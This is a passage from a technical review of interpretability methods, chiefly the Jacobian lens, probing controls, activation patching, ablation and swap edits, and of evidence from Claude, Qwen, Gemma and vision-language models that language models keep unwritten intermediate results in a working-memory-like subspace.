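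They tested this account on two-layer transformers that learned to track three hidden variables, each moving around a ring at a different speed. As they predicted, the lens ranked the variables from slowest to fastest in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The models were tiny, and the analysis omits effects on the same position, which the original lens includes, so it is uncertain how closely the analysis describes Claude.

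If it does carry over, an intermediate result that the model uses once, in a way peculiar to one type of problem, could have a weak J-lens direction even though the answer depends on it. Evidence that J-lens contents persist from token to token would also be weaker than it looks, because the lens favours directions whose influence stays steady over several tokens. Ostrow and colleagues similarly argue that, in the experiments where Claude kept a concept in mind while copying an unrelated sentence, a lens with this bias should pick up the concept because it stays relevant at every position.

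Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, question how different the J-lens is from a fitted prediction. Let f(h) be the average of the final-layer activations at the current and later positions, as a function of the present activation h. If activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

E[∂f/∂h] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h. The J-lens would then amount to a regression that predicts average future activations instead of the next token.

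This argument depends on the assumption that activations are Gaussian. Take f(h) = h³ in one dimension. If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the regression slope are both 3. If h is always either 1 or −1, with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the regression line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1. Ostrow and colleagues reject the argument for this reason, since transformer activations are far from Gaussian. Yan and colleagues allow for the mismatch and estimate that in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it grows with distance from the final layer, as does the error from treating a nonlinear computation as linear.

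Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of source-target position pairs accounts for most of the size of the Jacobians. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, its average score for recovering intermediate concepts rose from 18.7 to 22.1, but its score on two-step questions did not improve. The score counts the layer-position combinations at which the concept appears among the top ten tokens. Leaving out each position's effect on its own output lowered the average to 15.0, so part of what the lens picks up depends on information moving up through the layers at one position. They describe these results as work in progress.

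A J-lens readout doesn't prove that the model uses the information it shows, because the lens measures typical effects over a thousand unrelated texts, not what happens in one particular sum. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* treats its own J-lens readouts as purely descriptive for this reason.

### Where the readouts make sense

Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them by percentage of depth. They found that J-lens readouts are meaningful from about layer 38 to about layer 92 on this scale. Four statistics support these boundaries:

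1. **Agreement with the next token.** The top J-lens tokens almost never match the model's actual prediction in the early layers. The match rate ticks up at the start of the band, rises slowly within it, and jumps in the last few layers, where the readouts turn into the imminent output.
2. **Excess kurtosis.** This is near zero when scores are spread like random noise and high when a few tokens stand far above the rest. It is near zero for the first third of the model, then rises, and falls again near the end.
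3. **Autocorrelation across positions.** Within the band, the same token tends to stay at the top from one position to the next more often than chance would predict. In the early layers and the last few, it mostly doesn't.
4. **Effective dimensionality.** In the early layers, the J-lens directions for the whole vocabulary are squeezed into a small subspace. They spread out sharply at the start of the band and somewhat further at its end.

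All four come from the J-lens, so they might reflect the method more than the model. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The model's processing does seem to change there, which makes the lower boundary more believable. The exact edges are less certain, because sampling only 25 layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and the transitions are more gradual in some models.

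The early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or they may contain it in a form the J-lens can't read. Either way, both the squeezed directions and the growing errors that Yan and colleagues estimate would make the lens unreliable there. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) discusses a variant called the R-lens, which changes the rules for tracing effects back through the layers. This can change which directions stand out, especially in early layers, so the findings there seem to depend partly on the choice of method. In a 60-layer model with the same proportions as Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens could completely miss an intermediate result that the model computed and used within the first 22 layers.

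### Single tokens and missing relations

The J-lens can name only what has a token of its own. The number 21 often does, but 48,371 usually doesn't, and in one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples the unwritten intermediate "photosynthesis" appeared only as "phot". They built an alternative, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to it, averaged the activations at the end of those passages, and computed

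t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for the word, μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. This is a difference of means with a correction for shared noise, like the step from (1, 0) to (1, −1) in the probe example. The template lens did find "photosynthesis", but it sometimes skips to the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. This is unsurprising, because its passages all stop just before the model is about to write the word.

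A readout is also only a list of concepts, without the relations between them. Suppose a problem implies that Ann has 21 apples and Bob has 42. A list containing "Ann", "Bob", "21" and "42" would look the same if Ann had 42 and Bob had 21. A model that reasons about them must keep track of who has which number, and the J-lens doesn't show how. The monkey recordings revealed more of this structure, because each rank in the sequence had its own subspace. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that models organise their contents in a similar way, which would make the list only a first approximation.

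Some readouts make no sense even inside the band. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

Since every token has a J-lens direction, there are more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, and together they typically span all of it. Any activation at all is then a weighted sum of J-lens directions, usually in infinitely many ways. To pick out something smaller, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors of the form

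a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k

where the v's are any k J-lens directions and none of the weights a is negative. They usually set k to 25 or less, and describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary.

The set depends heavily on k. With five directions spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, k = 1 gives five rays from the centre, which cover almost none of the plane. Raising k to 2 gives the whole plane, because combinations of neighbouring directions fill the gaps between the rays. In the model's thousands of dimensions, combinations of 25 directions come nowhere near filling the space, but a larger k still enlarges the set. The J-space is also not a subspace, because the sum of two of its members may need up to 50 directions, and the negative of a member usually lies outside it.

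To find the J-space part of an activation, Gurnee and colleagues use an algorithm that adds directions step by step to improve the approximation. The directions it selects can differ from those at the top of the ranked list. If "spider" and "spiders" have similar directions, both can score highly because of the same component of the activation, but one may be enough for the approximation.

The word "subspace" therefore fits individual items better than the whole store that might serve as working memory. The direction for 21 spans a line, and the directions for 21 and 31 span a plane in which an experimenter can exchange one for the other. The directions active at one layer and position span a subspace of at most 25 dimensions, but that subspace may be different for the next activation. An experimenter could not delete this kind of store by removing a fixed subspace, because removing the span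 of all the J-lens directions would leave nothing of the activation. They would have to identify the active directions in each activation. The number of dimensions does not show how much the store can hold, though it might if each item had a reserved subspace.

Different methods can also give quite different directions for the same content. Gurnee and colleagues used 25 J-lens directions to approximate each difference-of-means direction for unwritten intermediates such as China. These typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance of each original direction. The rest could be information about China that the model uses in ways the J-lens misses, or associated content that plays no part in answering the question.

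## How can one tell whether the model uses them?

If two methods give quite different directions for China, at most one of them can exactly match what the later layers read, and possibly neither does. A direction can also be a good readout of information the model doesn't use. Gurnee and colleagues found that when Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made Claude name the wrong language, but the same edit left its continuation in fluent Spanish. So the model evidently didn't rely on "Spanish" in the readouts to continue the text.

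### What a probe can learn by itself

Before asking whether the model uses the 21, one should ask whether the probe read it from the activations or computed it itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on their materials. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe for parts of speech could simply memorise that "walk" is a verb. It would score well without using any grammatical information from the model.

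Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. Each word gets a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and a second probe learns to predict these tags. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

For the sums, a researcher could assign a random "total" to every pair of numbers, so that 4 + 17 always counts as 33 and 30 − 9 as 12. Suppose a probe is tested on new problems containing pairs it saw in training, and gets 95% of the real totals right and 90% of the random ones. Its selectivity is only five points, and most of its success could come from memorising the total for each pair. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part-of-speech tagging were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

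A control has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a given activation from a chain of thought into another run will succeed. Copies from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

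Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74% accuracy on random tags, only 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other results suggested the opposite. An activation that identifies the word also determines the word's random tag, so high accuracy on the random-tag control task can reflect information in the activation.

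*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property. The model might still not use that information. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which activations that strongly tracked a concept had little or no effect on tasks involving that concept. Similarly, a model could encode 21 but reach 49 by multiplying out the bracket instead. The only way to find out is to change the activation and see what happens to the answer.

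### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, saves one component's activation, and substitutes it for the same component's activation in the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved activation is enough to change the answer, given everything else in the run.

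Patching a whole activation doesn't show which of its contents changed the answer. If someone copies the final activation of (14 + 17) * 2 + 7 into the run on (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the answer will become 69, but the patch may have carried the final answer, 69, and not the intermediate sum, 31. Patching only a candidate subspace narrows the possibilities, and so does using a source problem whose own answer isn't 69, as in DAS.

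A patch that has no effect is hard to interpret. Makelov and colleagues note that the model may represent the same thing elsewhere, or that normally inactive components may compensate when the usual signal changes.

Steering adds a multiple α of a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. When they added the J-lens direction for "lightning" to the activations on the user's message, Claude named lightning as the thought and didn't say the word earlier in its reply. Similar injections worked in most trials. This is good evidence that later computation can read the direction, but it doesn't show that the model normally reads it, because the experimenters put the content there themselves. The experimenter also chooses α, and for many directions a large enough α will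 change the output somehow.

Ablation tests necessity instead. The usual version subtracts the projection onto v, a direction of length one:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

If the model still answers 49 after the direction for 21 is ablated, it didn't need that direction, unless a backup took over. If it fails, either it needed the direction or the ablation broke something else. On two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as ablating the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. This suggests that the J-lens directions matter more to the model. However, their measure (the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities) shows only how much the output changed, so a change towards nonsense counts as much as a change towards a sensible alternative.

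### Swapping one item for another

Gurnee and colleagues' main test removes one item and inserts another in the same edit. Let v_s be the direction for the source item, here 21, and v_t the direction for the target item, 31. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The edit is

c = V†h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

where V† is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds how much of each direction the activation contains, and swap exchanges the two amounts.

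Take v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2.3, 0.4, 3). The third coordinate of h lies outside the plane of the two directions. Within the plane,

(2.3, 0.4) = 2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8)

so c = (2, 0.5). The activation contains 2 units of the 21 direction and 0.5 units of the 31 direction. After the swap it contains 0.5 and 2:

h′ = 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 3) = (1.7, 1.6, 3)

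The third coordinate is still 3, so whatever the model keeps there is intact.

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two directions overlap. The dot product of h with v_t is 2.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.7, but only 0.5 of that comes from the 31 direction. The other 1.2 comes from the 2 units of the 21 direction, each of which adds 0.6. An experimenter who mistook the dot products, 2.3 and 1.7, for the amounts would move only 2.3 − 1.7 = 0.6 units from the 21 direction to the 31 direction. This would leave 1.4 units of 21 and 1.1 of 31, so 21 would still be stronger, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model ignores these directions.

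When v_s and v_t have the same length, the swap also leaves the activation's length unchanged (in the example, its square is 14.45 before and after), so it is a gentler edit than steering or ablation. If the answer changes from 49 to 69, the swap was sufficient to redirect the calculation, and no other copy of 21 was strong enough to prevent it. If the answer stays at 49, the model may not use 21, or it may use 21 in a form that these two directions don't capture.

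A swap might also succeed because the direction for "spider" contains a little of the direction for "8", since spiders have eight legs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" could then insert some "6" directly, with no later step that looks up the number of legs. Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of intermediates with swaps of final answers, applied over different ranges of layers. If swapping intermediates worked by inserting the answers directly, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth, but the intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Direct insertion is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, though a small contribution would be hard to exclude.

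### Holding part of the activation still

Clamping holds chosen coordinates at the values they had in an unedited run while the experimenter changes something else. This tests whether the effect of the change passes through those coordinates.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it, and they edited the model's activations to swap that item for another. They built a vector for each concept by taking the activation just before Claude's response to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, made from 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space component carried only 6–7% of the variance. With all edits scaled to the same size, swapping along the J-space components put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials,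 compared with 5% for the remainders and 88% for the raw J-lens directions.

The 5% success rate might have come from a route that bypasses the J-space, or later layers might have detected the concept in the remainder and written it into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the edit while clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates to their usual values at every layer and position. If the effect had bypassed those coordinates, the clamp would have made no difference. The success rate fell to zero, so the small effect of the remainder seems to have passed through the J-space.

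### When a patch creates its own route

DAS can pick out a subspace that the model doesn't use in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a toy network that turns an input x into three hidden units and then combines them:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third passes x to the output.

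We can now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the diagonal (1, 1, 0). The hidden units are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their difference is (4, 0, 4). Its projection onto the diagonal is (2, 2, 0), so the patched units are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for an input of 5, as if the diagonal carried x, although the third unit is still 1. The first unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the patch converted it into activity in the second unit, which is normally 0.

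Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads detect the position of the repeated name and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to play almost no part. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction carrying the position signal, both in this MLP's hidden neurons and in the residual stream. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model answer "John".

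In the table below, the connected part of a direction is what remains after removing anything that later computation can't read. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect. Every direction in the residual stream can affect something, so the comparison there uses only what the three main name-picking heads can read. The third column gives the average drop in the model's preference for the right name, measured by the difference between the two names' scores. A drop of 100% means that no preference is left on average.

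| Location | What the patch replaces | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, layer 8 | Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, layer 8 | Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | Whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | Direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
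| Residual stream after layer 8 | Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, even though replacing the whole activation there did nothing useful. As in the toy network, most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that can't itself affect later computation. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching there. Every update at a position passes through the residual stream, so nothing can bypass the patch. This is reassuring for the working memory hypothesis, whose candidate subspaces are mostly in the residual stream.

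### The reply, and what remains of the dispute

Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they count as finding nothing. The model's preference for the right name can drop a lot without changing its answer. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference roughly halves, but the model still gives that name. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this, and argue that a single component with such an effect still matters because three of them together would change the answer.

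Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion in factual recall. Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger there, because the search trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may transfer only one particular answer, and it would probably fail on any other pair.

Their theoretical objection is that the test for the illusion also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the output weights are (0, 2, 1). The third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and its connected part, the projection onto those weights, is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this vector to patch 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this calculation, the test would reject the unit that Makelov and colleagues say carries the signal.

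However, the calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than length one, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a patch using directions of length one. When the vector, which points along (0, 2, 1), is scaled to that length, the patch gives the full 5. The connected part of the diagonal scales to the same vector and also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the third unit from the diagonal. This happens because only one direction in the toy network affects the output. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where hundreds of directions do.

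The Jacobian lens would also give the direction (0, 2, 1) for this network, since the direction's entries are the effects of the three units on the output. Patching 5 into 1 along this direction produces the hidden units (1, 1.6, 1.8), and 3.2 of the increase of 4 in the output comes through the silent second unit. So choosing a direction by its effect on the output, as the Jacobian lens does, doesn't guarantee that an edit changes the output through the model's normal pathway.

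Both groups agree that GPT-2 Small keeps the position signal in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found a direction there that produced the predicted answer 70% of the time, compared with 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about what it means when a patch works through a normally inactive route. Wu and colleagues consider it a fact about the network's geometry, because activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues concede that there is no agreed definition of the true explanation, but they found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to believe that the directions reflect anything the model learned. On the narrower question of whether a model uses 21 in its ordinary runs, Makelov and colleagues have the better case, because a route that is active only during the patch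 is no evidence of ordinary use.

### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

DAS restricts itself to rotations of the activation, which keeps the search linear, but a model might store the total in a more complicated way. A more general method would allow any function that translates between activations and the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm, so such a match is not evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

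Roughly, the map can do the computation itself. Suppose a model multiplies out the bracket and never computes 21. A powerful enough map, like a flexible enough probe, could still add the 4 and the 17. When the experimenter changes this "21" to 31, the map could find and insert an activation that makes the model answer 69. The experiment would succeed perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model does the sum.

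A test of this kind therefore needs an assumption about how the model encodes information, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy unless the map is restricted to be linear. But a linear search can miss a value that the model stores non-linearly. The usual measure also assumes that different variables occupy separate activations, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that this may not hold in real networks. Researchers can propose only a few of the many possible algorithms, so a good match for one doesn't rule out an equally good match for another.

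### Edits outside the normal range

Training fits later layers to the activations that occur in ordinary runs, but an edit can produce activations that never occur in those runs. In the toy network, every normal activation has the form (x, 0, x), whereas the patched one was (3, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues also saw a patch produce abnormal activations in GPT-2 Small. It turned a very small difference in the MLP's output between the two name orders into a large one in the opposite direction.

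Ablation is especially prone to this because zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. If the amount along a direction normally varies between 8 and 12, setting it to 0 gives the later layers an extreme signal instead of no signal. Setting it to its average instead helps in this case, but not always. If the model arranges totals around a circle, their average is the centre of the circle, where no real total lies.

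Ablation results are harder to interpret when directions overlap. Suppose an experimenter ablates the 31 direction from the activation in the swap example, h = (2.3, 0.4, 3). The dot product is 1.7, so the edit subtracts 1.7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and leaves (1.28, −0.96, 3). The activation contained only 0.5 units of the 31 direction, so subtracting 1.7 leaves −1.2. The dot product with the 21 direction also falls, from 2.3 to 1.28, although the edit was meant to remove only the 31. If the model then got the sum wrong, it would look as though it had needed the 31, but either of these side effects could have caused the error.

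Gurnee and colleagues ran some swaps at double strength, which has a similar problem. In the example, doubling the change leaves −1 units of 21 and 3.5 units of 31, but their definition of the J-space excludes negative amounts. Even an ordinary swap creates an unusual combination, because the prompt still contains 4 + 17 while the activation now contains 31. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because the test has to separate the intermediate result from the numbers that produced it.

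### Controls for a convincing test

Several controls help to distinguish use of the 21 from damage, hidden copies and artificial routes:

1. Make random edits of equal size. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about 1/64 of an activation's length, so removing one removes very little. The control must therefore match the size of the change, and not just the number of directions. When Gurnee and colleagues tested how deleting J-space content affected Claude's descriptions of its own experience, they included random perturbations of matched size, which had little effect. A direction for some other real concept is a harder control, because later layers are more likely to respond to it.
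2. Edit the complementary component. If the candidate subspace holds the working copy of 21, a change of the same size to everything else that correlates with 21 should do much less. For directions found in an MLP, removing the part that later layers can't read should also leave most of the effect intact.
3. Clamp the candidate coordinates while editing elsewhere. If the complementary component still has some effect, this shows whether the effect passes through the candidate subspace or around it.
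4. Predict specific wrong answers. The swap that turns 49 into 69 should also turn 64 into 94 in (4 + 17) * 3 + 1. A damaged model might give almost any number, and an edit that merely promoted "69" would give the wrong answer to the second problem. It would take a remarkable coincidence for the same edit to produce both predicted answers unless later steps were calculating with the 31.

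## Do other models and methods show the same?

Anthropic's researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude's J-space, and Claude answered 6 instead of 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. But they tested only their own model, with directions from their own lens. One would want similar results from other researchers and models, and preferably other methods, before concluding anything about language models in general.

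### A replication on Qwen

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, saw an advance draft of Anthropic's paper and tried to reproduce its results for the collection of commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. They used 25 text sequences instead of Anthropic's thousand and wrote new test questions to suit a weaker model.

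| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked far above others |
| Reporting a concept | Swaps had a weak effect in the expected direction |
| Thinking of something on instruction | Moderate success |
| Bands of layers with similar geometry | Similar, but less clean |
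| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the intermediate had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated. The results are less encouraging for serial reasoning, because they were worst on two-step questions, rhymes and arithmetic, the tests that most require the model to work something out and then use it.

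He says the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to experimenter error or the weaker model. The arithmetic failure might also be due to the lens itself, because many models split numbers into single digits. If Qwen does, 21 is two tokens and has no J-lens direction.

Nanda also scored the readouts leniently, using the harmonic mean of the ranks at which the intermediate appeared. If it ranks 1st for one prompt and 100th for another, the score is 2 / (1 + 1/100), or about 2, which looks excellent even though the lens missed half the cases.

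### Lookup or association?

The two-step questions are more informative than the outright failures. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model could work out France and then look up its capital. Nanda describes an alternative in which the model does both halves in parallel. Champagne would suggest something French, "capital city" would suggest a capital, and adding the two would give Paris.

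A small calculation shows why this could be mistaken for a lookup. If the three coordinates of an activation stand for French, Chinese and capital city, the directions are (1, 0, 0) for France, (0, 1, 0) for China, (1, 0, 1) for Paris and (0, 1, 1) for Beijing. The champagne prompt produces (1, 0, 1), and scoring each word by its dot product with the activation gives 2 for Paris and 1 for Beijing. Replacing the France direction with the China direction changes the activation to (0, 1, 1), which gives 2 for Beijing and 1 for Paris. The answer changes as it would with a lookup, even though this model does not perform one.

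Swapping Paris for Beijing also turns (1, 0, 1) into (0, 1, 1). So if the model only adds associations, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well at the same layers. If it looks up the capital, swapping the country should work better at some layers, where the model has the country but not yet the capital. Claude showed this pattern. Qwen didn't, and on some of the prompts Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well.

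He argues that the difference disappeared because the facts Qwen could handle were too easy, involving pairs such as France and Paris that are related in this linear way. That is plausible, but he hasn't shown that harder questions would restore the difference. The Qwen results don't yet show that the model uses the country as an intermediate step.

Nanda is nonetheless convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, mostly because of Anthropic's experiments rather than his own. He says he already suspected this, so he didn't need much evidence. He thinks the J-lens only approximates the directions the model uses, and that the errors matter more for edits than for readouts because an edit moves only part of the concept and adds some noise. This would explain why readouts replicated better than swaps.

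Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", and his team unexpectedly found these in the J-lens readouts after ambiguous sentences, including puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. Subtracting the tokens' directions made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. But ablating the directions had little effect, and steering at any single position didn't work, so the evidence of a causal role is preliminary. If it holds up, the J-space contains signals about what kind of processing to do as well as the results of processing. In the terms used earlier, these signals would be mode switches rather than stored items.

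Smaller checks on other models mostly concern readouts. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, describes applying the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is the same kind of readout as in Claude, in a far smaller model. But without an edit to the activations, the readout doesn't show that the model used "spider" to reach the answer "eight".

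### Countries that appear only as flags

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, applied the lens to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a national flag and asked for the country's capital. This is a good test of intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out, because the country's name appears nowhere in the prompt.

Anthropic's kind of swap worked only partly. In one example, swapping the directions for "Canada" and "Australia" made the model say that the Canadian flag was Australia's, but it still gave the capital as Ottawa. Huang and Wang then chose a larger set of J-lens directions for each country, picking those that best reconstructed how the activation for its flag differed from those for other flags. Canada's set included "Canadian" and "maple".

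They ran the model on both flags with the same question and, as in DAS, copied the component along both countries' directions from the Australian run into the Canadian one. The answer changed to Canberra. With five directions per country, this worked for nearly every pair of flags. Sets of directions made from different forms and translations of the country's name redirected fewer than half of the answers, even with about eight directions per country. This suggests that much of the information the model uses about a country lies in directions that don't name it.

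But the edit may have transferred the capital rather than the country. The run on the Australian flag was also answering the capital question, so its later layers contained Canberra, and Huang and Wang edited every layer of the language part of the model. They reduced this risk by excluding tokens for the capitals when choosing directions, but the remaining directions could still overlap with the one for Canberra. A cleaner test would take the Australian component from a run that asked about something else, such as the currency.

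The same problem affects their 40 longer questions, which asked for facts about the capital, such as its river, its airport code or the year its metro opened. Replacing the country's component often produced the answer for the new country, and replacing the components for both the country and its capital worked better. Replacing the whole activation worked every time, as expected when the other run has already found the answer. In one success, changing Canada to Greece turned "Ottawa, Ontario" into "Athens, Attica". The model wrote the capital before the region, so the capital was no longer unspoken when it named the region.

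One of the failures is better evidence that the edit carried more than a finished answer. When Huang and Wang changed Denmark to Jamaica, the airport code changed from CPH to SIN. An edit that only transplanted the answer should have given KIN, the code for Jamaica's capital. However, this is a single example, and the edit may just have confused the model.

Huang and Wang also tested whether the model needs the country directions. When they copied the component along sets of 35 directions from a run with the flag into a run with a plain grey image, the model recovered about 85% of the capitals. But when they replaced the component in the flag run with the one from the grey run, most answers stayed correct. The component was both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of cases. They suggest that other components can also support the answer. Across nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma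 families, the larger models depended less on these directions. These results are some evidence against a single store that all later steps read from, though they fit a model that keeps several copies.

The layout of the layers also varied between models. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the J-lens directions spread out over more dimensions partway through the language layers, as they do in Claude. In Gemma 3, they stayed concentrated in fewer dimensions until near the output (or throughout, in the 12B version), even though concepts became readable in the middle layers. Huang and Wang chose the workspace's boundaries by hand, partly from the same readouts, and acknowledge that those readouts don't independently confirm them.

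The study took every set of directions from the lens, so it tests more models but not other methods. Huang and Wang also summarise other work that limits what can be concluded from the J-lens. Zahedi and colleagues found that in two-step capital questions, they could read the unwritten state or country at both the city name and the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city name changed the answer more often. This agrees with Merin's finding that Qwen2.5-7B uses the country at an earlier position. Kawada and Kellis compared runs in which Llama and Qwen accepted an answer supplied in the prompt with runs in which they didn't. Exchanging the part of the activation that the J-lens could reconstruct didn't change the acceptance rate, but exchanging the rest reduced it. So whatever makes these models accept a supplied answer seems to be mostly outside the J-space.

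### A subspace found without the lens

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't involve the J-lens. The researchers gave models from the Llama and Qwen families a reverse dictionary task. The prompt contains pairs of descriptions and words, then a new description, and the model must supply the word. Llama-3.1 70B got 75% right after one example and 88% after 24.

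To find a shared subspace, they recorded the activation at the last token for many descriptions and looked for coordinates that agree across layers. If X_ℓ is a table with one activation per row at layer ℓ, the method learns a matrix W_ℓ for each layer so that

X_ℓ W_ℓ ≈ G

where G is a single table of coordinates for all the layers. "Spider" might have the coordinates (3, 1) at both layer 45 and layer 70, even if the directions that produce the 3 and the 1 have changed in between. In Llama-3.1 70B, such a subspace emerged around layers 36 to 40 of 80. The coordinates then stayed almost the same while the directions drifted gradually, which is the kind of moving code that neuroscientists have described in brains.

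Xu and colleagues tested the subspace in several ways:

- **Restoring.** They corrupted part of the prompt and copied only the subspace component from an intact run. When they corrupted the example descriptions, this recovered 91% of the lost log-probability of the right word at around layer 40. For the example words the figure was 88%. For the new description it was 98% at around layer 42, and still 82% at layer 78.
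- **Ablating.** Removing the component lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers. This would take a probability of 0.8 to below 0.3. Performance didn't collapse, which suggests some redundancy.
- **Isolating.** Keeping only the component and deleting everything else preserved nearly the original performance, except in the final layers.
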